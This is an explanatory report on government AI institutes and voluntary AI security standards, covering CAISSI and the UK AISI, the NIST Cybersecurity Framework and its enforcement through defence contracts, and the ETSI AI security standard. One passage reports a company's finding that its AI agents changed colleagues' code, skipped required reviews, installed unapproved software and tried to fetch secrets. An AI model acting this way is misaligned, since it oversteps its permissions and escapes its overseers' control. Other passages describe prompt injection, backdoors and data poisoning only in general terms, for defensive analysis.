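# Voluntary AI security standards from government institutes, and their limits without power to compel access or punish developers

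## What government AI institutes may and may not do

A government AI institute is a public body that studies advanced AI systems, tests them for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and publishes advice on how to build and run them securely. Britain and the United States set up the first ones in 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since followed, including France and Japan. The institutes deal mostly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies build nearly all of these models. Neither the British nor the American institute can order such a company to hand over a model, hold back a release or pay a fine. Companies choose whether to share their models with these two institutes and whether to follow their advice.

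### The two institutes

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. NIST was founded in 1901 and specialises in measurement. It keeps official US time with atomic clocks and is widely credited for American encryption, cellular and internet standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Its governing statute authorises it to work on measurement, conduct research and support voluntary industry standards, but gives it no general authority to license products or penalise the companies that sell them. When Congress extended that work to AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, it asked NIST for a risk management framework and required the framework to be voluntary. A NIST guideline therefore binds a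 company only if Congress, a court, a purchasing office or a customer's contract makes it binding.

The US institute began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) presented the change as a turn toward national security and deregulation. In autumn 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order kept the government's existing definition of AI, as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

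The centre has no statute of its own. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The executive branch can reorganise the centre as it likes. In October the news website The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed the story without confirmation from the White House or the Commerce Department.

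On its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute sets itself six tasks:

- to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
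- to assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- to look for vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
- to coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods of evaluation;
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and to secure American dominance of international standards.

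The list is almost word for word the one in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* on the 2025 conversion, with "SI" in place of "AI". None of the tasks involves ordering a company to do anything, and the last even has the US institute advocate against compulsion by other governments.

The UK institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within the government's science and technology department, on the page that carries *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), an open letter from its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. The US centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*,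 an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

### Guidelines, standards, codes and regulations

A guideline is a published recommendation that companies have no legal duty to follow. A government agency can write one alone, though it often asks for comments first. A technical standard is a specification agreed on by the members of a standards body. The most relevant bodies here are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization); ETSI, which began in European telecommunications; and CEN-CENELEC, two organisations that write Europe-wide standards. Experts from companies do much of the drafting, and the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

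Governments can still supply the first draft of a standard. NIST runs a consortium of about 280 organisations, and one of its task groups will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards to be submitted to a process led by the private sector, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. It is hard to judge how much the consortium has contributed so far, because NIST had not published any record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments up to its relaunch in May 2026, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported.

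A code of practice sets out how companies in a particular industry should behave. A ministry or regulator typically writes it with the industry. Some codes are only advice, while others are backed by a statute, so a company that follows the code has evidence that it met a legal duty. A regulation is a legally binding rule made by a legislature, or by a ministry or agency using authority the legislature has delegated. It usually carries a sanction for violations, such as a fine, a release ban or the loss of a licence.

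All four could include the same instruction, such as "Test the model against known attacks before release," and the engineers would do the same work. The four differ in what happens when a company skips the test.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

In its narrowest sense, AI security means keeping intruders away from the model. Intruders want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run it. Outsiders can also extract a model's valuable abilities without the weights, usually by collecting its answers in bulk, which the industry calls distillation. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill of October 2026, would have NIST define distillation attacks together with industry and develop voluntary standards against them. NIST would have a year to publish the standards after developing them, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber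 Defense Standards* pointed out that the bill sets no deadline for developing them.

The phrase can also refer to the product the customer uses. In this sense, a secure product resists attacks such as instructions hidden in a web page that the AI system will read, or a planted backdoor, which is a concealed trigger that changes how the system behaves.

"Security" also has a newer meaning for AI agents, which are systems that use tools over many steps to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Here it means that the agent stays within its assigned task, and there may be no attacker. Miller's opinion article *Cyber security* describes what his company, HelmGuard, found when it began to monitor its own agents. They changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed outside software without approval, and one tried to fetch secrets from live systems. All of this happened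 50 to 100 steps into a task, where nobody would ordinarily look. This is one company's account of itself, but Miller's point about visibility is fair.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. For example, encrypting the weights will not restrain an agent that already has valid passwords. Much of the institutes' testing instead measures how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. A model that is well guarded, hard to trick and obedient could still be dangerous by that measure.

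### What a tester can get hold of

An outside tester who can use only the public interface has the same access as any customer. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the tester learns that the safeguards blocked that wording, but learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. To find that out, the tester needs a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers "frequently" give the US institute such versions, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement of its testing agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

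A tester who has a model's weights can run it on government machines, retrain it and study its internal workings without the developer watching. This requires nobody's consent if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights. The US institute, for example, has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model in June 2026. The leading American companies have closed models, and only the developer can grant access to those weights.

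Internal documents and staff can show how a company trained a model, what its own tests found, and how it is already using an unreleased system. Even extensive questioning of a finished model will not reliably reveal these things.

The timing of a test matters as much as its depth. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the American agreements allow tests both before and after release, and that some can take place in classified settings. Developers can still change the product in response to a finding before release, but mostly cannot after an open-weight release because no one can recall the copies.

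### To see, to test, to stop, to punish

The term "oversight" is often used for four different powers without distinguishing them. The power to see is a right to demand documents, incident reports and answers. The power to test is a right to examine the model at whatever depth the tester chooses. The power to stop is a right to delay, restrict or withdraw a release, and the power to punish is a right to penalize developers who disobey. A government can have one of these powers without the others. For example, an agency may receive every incident report but be unable to halt the system that caused the incidents.

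The two institutes can examine and test models only with developers' permission, and they cannot stop or punish developers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), which reviews earlier research on the first such institutes, concludes that they lack binding authority and cannot compel a pause or impose sanctions. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached much the same view of the British institute. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), states that AISI "is not a regulator". By the committee's account, a company can cooperate with AISI and still release a model that AISI has not seen, keep quiet about an incident, or take no action when it and the public disagree about what is safe. The lack of guaranteed action seems the most serious of these limits. A company that expects a favourable result has good reason to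 admit testers, so the arrangement can work smoothly for years without anyone learning what happens when a test goes badly and the company disagrees.

There is still a case for relying on developers' permission. Bollinger and colleagues report that developers trust the UK institute enough to let it join in testing before release, a level of access that they say no other independent body has achieved. They also report that closeness to industry creates a risk of capture and reduces the appetite for enforcement. Critics of compulsion add that companies may keep their products out of the country. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But Britain had no law on access to frontier models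 in those years, so such a law cannot explain the UK figure. The committee gives a stronger reason for caution, which is that the developers of most of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

New powers would not necessarily go to the institutes either. The American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026, would require developers to give their models to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA could test the models and would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, for its review. Developers could generally release a model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its own deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts the bill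 with President Trump's order of June 2026, which expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Saxena reported that a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have independent verification organisations review developers. The EU gave its AI Office the power to demand access and impose fines.

### How a voluntary text can still change conduct

- **Information:** a test or a guideline can show a company a weakness that it did not know about and would rather fix.
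- **Coordination:** companies that need their products to work together, or that want to compare safety measures, gain from using one text, whoever wrote it.
- **Purchasing conditions:** a government department or a large customer can refuse to buy from a supplier that does not follow the guideline.
- **Liability:** a court may treat a recognised standard as the measure of reasonable care, and a legislature may go further with a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it followed the named standard.
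- **The prospect of law:** a company may comply early because it expects a legal duty, or because it hopes that good behaviour will make one unnecessary.

The strength of that last motive depends on how likely a law looks, and in late 2026 one looked more likely than before, though not imminent. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In August, ITPro's *Reports* noted that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Reuters he would consider a law requiring testing before release if circumstances changed.

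In October the British government added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. Miller describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which people lose "oversight or control" of an agent. Secondary legislation is to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, and much will depend on it. Miller reports that when an MP asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

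## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework: how a voluntary text became a requirement

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a guide that helps an organisation work out which cyber risks it faces and what to do about them. NIST published the first version in 2014, nine years before the AI institutes opened, so there has been time to see how a voluntary NIST text is used. Presidents, defence officials and state legislatures have since attached consequences to the framework, or to more detailed NIST publications on the same subject.

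### How the framework came about

The framework began as a substitute for a law. In 2011 and 2012, Congress worked on several bills to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, but passed none of them. President Obama responded with an executive order in February 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) describes the order as an attempt to improve security through voluntary cooperation and the powers that regulators already had.

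The White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework and a year to finish it. NIST had to consult infrastructure owners, take public comments and build on existing industry standards as far as possible. The framework therefore reorganised practices that many companies already knew, which probably made it easier to accept.

The same order took steps towards making security standards compulsory. It told the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to report within 120 days on whether to write security standards into contracts. Regulators had to report whether they had clear authority to base requirements on the framework, and propose action if their current rules were too weak. However, the order gave no agency any new regulatory power. It also barred the Department of Homeland Security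 from placing commercial IT products or consumer IT services on its list of infrastructure at greatest risk, which left much of the software industry outside the part of the programme that received the closest attention.

NIST published version 1.0 in February 2014. The Energy Department then worked with energy companies on guidance for their sector, according to the department's *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity (EO 13636)*. Version 2.0 followed in February 2024 and addressed organisations of every kind.

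### Outcomes without instructions

Version 2.0 has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. SaltyCloud's *NIST CSF 2.0* (2026) counts 22 categories and 106 subcategories within them. Each subcategory is an outcome, and one under "protect" is that users, services and hardware are authenticated. *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (2024), by Pascoe, Quinn and Scarfone, does not prescribe how to achieve these outcomes but links to other publications on controls and practices.

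An organisation applies the list by writing a current profile of the outcomes it achieves and a target profile of the outcomes it wants. Suppose a water company finds that its engineers all sign in to the pumping controls with one shared password. Its current profile will show a weakness in authentication. Its target profile might include individual accounts with a second check at sign-in, and the company would then put the cost of the change in next year's budget. The company can also place itself in one of four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", which describe how thoroughly it manages risk.

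This flexibility lets a small clinic and a national bank use the same text, but it leaves little to enforce. Each organisation sets its own target, and NIST issues no certificate. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had failed the framework, because it has no pass mark. The NIST texts that came to carry real penalties are more specific.

### From advice to orders and contracts

Federal agencies were the first to be required to use the framework. In May 2017 President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which said that each agency head "shall use" it. The White House gave agencies 90 days to send a risk management report to the Department of Homeland Security and the president's budget office. The Obama administration had not explicitly told agencies to use the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser,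 said that agencies would now "practice what we preach", MeriTalk reported. The order made agency heads answerable to the president but placed no duty on private companies.

Defence contracts imposed security requirements on private companies through a different text, NIST Special Publication 800-171. It applies to contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret material such as engineering drawings. Its requirements are much closer to instructions than the framework's outcomes. For example, the framework lists user authentication as an outcome, while SP 800-171 requires multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code, whenever someone signs in over a network.

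A standard Defense Department contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to implement SP 800-171. Two companion clauses require the contractor to assess itself and post the score in a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points, the number of requirements, and loses one, three or five points for each requirement it has not met, depending on the requirement's importance. The score can fall as low as -203.

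### What happens when the score is false

The case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows how each step leads to the next. Its contracts with the Army and the Air Force required it to implement every control in SP 800-171. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it the true score was -142. It did not update the score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company admitted these facts when it settled for $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Foley & Lardner (2025) add that the company had left 78% of the required controls unimplemented, and that the settlement does not indicate that anyone stole protected information.

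The government could therefore recover money without showing that an intruder had caused any damage. Its case rested on the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government. According to the National Law Review, a contractor's invoices become false claims if it accepts a security clause, says it complies, and then bills the government while knowing of deficiencies. A contractor that loses at trial owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000.

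NIST wrote the list of controls but did not score the company, investigate it or bring the case. The Justice Department credits six offices with the settlement, including military investigators and the local US attorney, but not NIST. If MORSECORP had skipped the same controls while selling only to private customers, the False Claims Act would not have applied. If it had honestly reported its score of -142, it might have lost its contracts, but the government would have known that controls were missing.

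In a smaller case, LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, had reported a perfect 110 under two Navy contracts, but government assessors later gave it -170. It agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. Half of that was restitution, so the company paid double the agreed loss instead of the triple it risked at trial, according to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026). The settlement equaled roughly three quarters of the approximately $682,000 LOGZONE had received under the contracts during the period in question. Unlike MORSECORP, LOGZONE made no public admission, and the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that the claims are allegations only.

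Such cases are still few. MORSECORP's was the ninth settlement under a cyber-fraud initiative the Justice Department began in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), and the two largest were about $11 million each. In one of these, the health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net paid $11,253,400 over a different NIST text, SP 800-53, while denying the allegations, Alston & Bird reported. In September 2026 Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*. A small contractor might not survive a payment of that size. For a company as large as Centene or Honeywell it is a modest expense, and the risk of losing government business probably matters more.

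### Who checks the score

MORSECORP and LOGZONE had both graded their own work, and both were wrong by more than 240 points. The Defense Department's answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme to verify that contractors have done what their contracts require. Phase 1 relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm.

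The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026 and began a 60-day review, as Wakeman reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (2026). On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments. Contractors must still assess themselves and implement SP 800-171, so a false score is as risky for a contractor as before, but for now the government has given up the check most likely to find one early.

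Cost was a large part of the complaint against outside assessment. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee in November that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix whatever was missing. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lattie wanted the Pentagon to reduce the number of companies that have to meet the standard, without lowering it, by marking more precisely which information needs protection.

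Many contractors seem to have carried on regardless. In a survey from summer 2026, 78.2% said they were still working towards certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments, and the 78.2% includes companies that were already certified and had nothing to delay. The answers about private contracts are more informative. Only 23.3% of prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon, said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Another 39.5% had not decided. A subcontractor may therefore still need a certificate that the government no longer requires.

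### Safe harbours in state law

State legislatures have used NIST texts to offer companies protection from lawsuits. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives businesses a defence against tort suits that blame a data breach on inadequate security. To qualify, a business must have written, maintained and followed a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a framework named in the act. The named frameworks include the Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171, SP 800-53 and several texts from other bodies, such as the ISO 27000 series. When a framework is revised, businesses that rely on it have one year to conform to the new version. NIST's publication of version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework therefore changed what Ohio companies relying on it had to do to keep their legal protection, without a vote by Ohio legislators on the new text.

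To use the defence, a company has to prove that it conformed, which may be hard with a framework that leaves so much to the user's judgement. The defence covers only tort claims, so a customer can still sue for breach of contract. Ohio does not penalise a company that ignores all the listed frameworks, but if sued, that company has to argue without the act's defence that its security was reasonable.

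Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021. Connecticut passed a narrower protection that year, shielding companies with a recognised programme from punitive damages, the extra sums a court may award to punish. Texas adopted a similar shield in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

### Adoption and effect

It is hard to say how many companies use the Cybersecurity Framework. The 2013 order told the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to report every year on participation by the operators at greatest risk. But in 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the 16 sectors. They had taken first steps toward determining it in four others and no steps in the remaining nine.

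Surveys of companies can fill some of this gap, but a company that says it uses the framework may have done anything from completing a full set of profiles to holding one meeting about it. Companies may also overstate their use. In the defence cases, MORSECORP and LOGZONE overstated their compliance with a much more precise text, even though their statements to the government carried legal liability, and an anonymous survey gives a company even less reason to be careful.

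Evidence that adopters suffer fewer or cheaper breaches is weaker still. In 2020 the GAO reported that 12 organisations using the framework had described varying degrees of improvement. Their testimony is useful, but the GAO spoke only to existing users and had no comparison group. The agencies had no figures on improvement across their sectors, and they named the lack of precise measurements and the framework's voluntary nature among the obstacles.

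Comparing breach rates between users and non-users would not settle the matter either, because careful firms adopt the framework first. If companies with an experienced security chief have half as many breaches as others and are twice as likely to adopt the framework, users will have fewer breaches on average even if the framework changes nothing. Better detection can bias the comparison the other way, since a company that improves its monitoring will discover intrusions it used to miss and may look worse for a while.

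A researcher could get better evidence by following contractors before and after a clause first applied to them and comparing them with similar firms that had no such clause, or by comparing Ohio businesses with those in neighbouring states around 2018. So far, contract clauses and lawsuits have clearly made some companies spend money on NIST's controls, but nobody has convincingly shown how much this reduced the harm from attacks.

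### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST followed much the same method for the voluntary AI framework that Congress had requested in 2020. It published several drafts for comment and held workshops before releasing the text in January 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It aims to make AI systems trustworthy, which includes fairness and privacy as well as security. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

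The framework is now under revision, partly for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST (2023) notes in the framework's online edition. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to preserve the framework's core structure. They wrote that companies had "invested heavily" in implementing it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). This lobbying is decent evidence that companies find the framework useful. But the associations also praised it for being voluntary, and some of their members may value it partly as an alternative to regulation.

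A partnership led by the Treasury, with executives from more than 100 financial institutions, produced a version of it for the financial sector in February 2026. That version has 230 controls, including a procedure for choosing outside suppliers of AI. It is not mandatory either, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. But a bank whose supervisors helped to develop it may not feel entirely free to ignore it.

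Texas has gone further and attached a legal benefit. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits a fairly short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed but did not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be fixed.

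Under the Texas act, a company has a defence if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. This encourages firms to look for violations, but the defence's value depends on the risk of prosecution under a narrow list of prohibitions. Because the act refers to the latest version, a revision ordered by the federal government could change the terms of the Texas defence. Colorado included a comparable defence in its 2024 AI act, but postponed the act before it could take effect. State laws on frontier developers, such as California's and New York's, instead impose duties directly.

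### Cybersecurity controls for AI: still in draft

Two further NIST projects apply the older cybersecurity texts to AI. The first, the Cyber AI Profile, adds AI-specific considerations to the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft in December 2025, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For instance, a company that follows the framework's advice to keep an inventory of its software might now also have to track its models and training data.

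NIST planned to issue a fuller public draft during 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November its project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". Lawyers nevertheless advise companies to pay attention. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that the profile could become a benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who want to show that a company's security was unreasonable. Some newer guidance refers directly to version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, including the voluntary AI incident practices of October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

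The second project, the control overlays, would be easier to enforce. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay is a selection from it, adjusted and explained for a particular situation. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* calls overlays "fully-specified" sets of controls, which the Cybersecurity Framework deliberately avoids. NIST plans five: for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The last would most directly affect companies that build frontier models, because the project covers components such as model weights and training data.

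None of the five was finished by early December 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. The page's latest news is the project's name change in October. Predictive AI, which includes tools such as credit scoring, is very different from the systems that most worry the AI institutes.

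Federal purchasing rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53 in some settings, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out. The article predicts that agencies will put another draft, SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centres, into contracts in the same way. Once NIST finishes an overlay, an agency could add it to its next contract without waiting for Congress, and a contractor that falsely claimed to comply could then face the same kind of case as MORSECORP.

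Such a clause might cover only part of a frontier developer's work. The current defence clause protects the government's information on the contractor's systems. An AI company could legitimately earn a score of 110 for the network that holds the Navy's documents and keep the weights of its newest model on a separate network, where the clause does not apply.

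## The UK code of practice on AI cyber security and its adoption as a European standard

The UK government issued a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025, and the standards body ETSI adopted it as a European Standard that December. National standards bodies across Europe then had to publish it as a national standard. NIST had not finished its comparable AI security controls by December 2026.

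### From British guidelines to a European Standard

The code grew out of the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 27 November 2023. The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and developed the guidelines with its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Agencies from 18 countries, including Britain and the United States, endorsed them, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. Journal of Cyber Policy's *UK's NCSC Publishes "The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development"* lists Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft among the contributors.

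Britain's science and technology department built on this advice to write a code that companies could check themselves against. It consulted on a draft from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and published the final version on 31 January 2025. From the start, it planned to take the code to ETSI. The *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025) explains that the department chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast.

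ETSI's committee on securing AI completed the technical specification TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 15 April 2025. The European Standard, EN 304 223, has the same title. ETSI put it to national standards bodies on 8 September 2025, adopted it on 8 December and announced it on 14 January 2026.

ETSI hardly changed the British text and kept most provisions word for word. The definition of end-users still mentions the expectations that "the voluntary Code" has placed on developers, wording left over from the UK document. The UK government promised to update its own version to match ETSI's. In May 2026, the page for its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) still showed no update since publication, but the delay makes little practical difference because the two texts are so similar.

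### Who has to do what

The standard has 13 principles, arranged in five phases from secure design to secure end of life. Under them are 72 separate items that a company can track, by the count of ETSI (2025). Most of the duties fall on three roles:

- **Developers** create or adapt an AI model or system.
- **System operators** put it to work in their own organisation's infrastructure.
- **Data custodians** control who may use the data and keep it intact.

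One company can hold several roles. For example, a bank that trains and runs its own fraud detector is both a developer and a system operator. The standard covers all kinds of AI that organisations deploy, including frontier models, but not systems that academics build purely for research.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do. A company that claims to follow the code must meet every requirement but may depart from the recommendations. Because the code is voluntary, even the requirements apply only to companies that choose to make that claim.

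Of the 72 items, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 are only recommendations. The proportion varies considerably between principles. Under the monitoring principle, operators "shall" log what the system and its users do, but only "should" analyse the logs. An operator could therefore meet the mandatory part of that principle without ever reading its logs.

After the consultation, the government changed whether several items in the code were compulsory ("shall") or optional ("should"). It made it compulsory for operators to explain a system's limitations to users, and optional for them to ensure that they can restore a system to a known good state after an attack. It also announced that continuous monitoring of infrastructure had become a "shall", but the published code uses "should".

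### Two principles in practice

If a software firm adapts an open-weight model into an assistant that answers a bank's customers, the firm is the developer and the bank is the system operator.

Principle 8, on documentation, applies mainly to the firm. The firm must keep an audit trail of how it designed the system and plans to maintain it, and must supply a cryptographic hash for each model component it hands over. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so the bank can check that it has received the genuine version. If the firm used public training data, it must also record where the data came from, how it obtained the data and how the model uses it. The code requires this because attackers can plant harmful material on public websites, and developers tend to discover it only after training, if at all.

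The rest of principle 8 is optional. The firm should show the bank its design documents, which should cover matters such as guardrails and likely failures. It should record the web address and download time of its training data. It should also log changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the assistant, though principle 2 already requires an audit trail that covers prompts. The web addresses could matter most, because if researchers announced that someone had poisoned a website last March, a firm with only a general description of its data might be unable to tell the bank whether the assistant had learned from that site.

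Under Principle 9, the firm must test everything it releases as part of a security assessment, and the bank must run its own tests before deployment, with the firm's support. Each would need a record of its tests. Both should use independent testers. The firm should share its findings with the bank. It should also check whether the assistant's answers reveal non-public details of the model or its training data, or give users unintended influence over the system.

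Principle 9 does not set a pass mark or list the attacks to try, and a developer does not have to let the UK institute examine its model. A firm could claim to have met the requirement whether it tried a few well-known attacks in an afternoon or hired specialists for six months.

The government cut the draft code's four provisions on testing to two, with less detail. Some respondents had found the draft rules too prescriptive, and there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The objection was reasonable, since a standard cannot sensibly require a method that experts have not agreed on, but the two remaining provisions give an auditor very little to check.

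### How ETSI adopts a text

ETSI is a not-for-profit organisation with over 900 members from more than 60 countries (ETSI, 2026), including companies, universities and governments. A proposal for a new standard needs the support of at least four members and the agreement of the relevant committee, whose members then draft the text. Once drafted, a technical specification such as TS 104 223 needs only the committee's approval. The secretariat then only tidies the text and publishes it, according to ETSI's *Standards making process*.

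A European Standard also needs the approval of national standards organisations. Each has 90 days to consult people in its country and submit a vote. ETSI weights the votes by country, and a draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes are in favour. The committee considers any technical comments from the consultation, and if it makes even minor technical changes, there is a second vote, which takes another 60 days. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on the day the first vote closed, so there was apparently no second vote.

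According to ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023), the national organisations must not start national work that could prejudice a standard while ETSI is preparing it. After adoption, they must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. For EN 304 223, the deadline for both was 30 September 2026. Estonia's version took effect earlier, on 31 December 2025, according to EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry in the Estonian standards catalogue.

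All these duties fall on standards bodies. For developers, the Estonian standard is voluntary, like the British code.

### What adoption changed

Buyers in more than 30 European countries can now refer to one standard, EN 304 223, in their contracts, and auditors can check the same 72 items for every supplier. The standard can also spread through supply chains, because an organisation that uses an outside provider must investigate that provider and should make sure it follows the standard too. For example, a hospital that adopts the standard has a reason to ask its software supplier about it, and the supplier has a reason to ask the company that made the model.

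ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that ETSI has matched the standard's requirements to two non-European documents, NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's AI security guidelines. A company that already follows either can see which parts of the ETSI standard it has covered.

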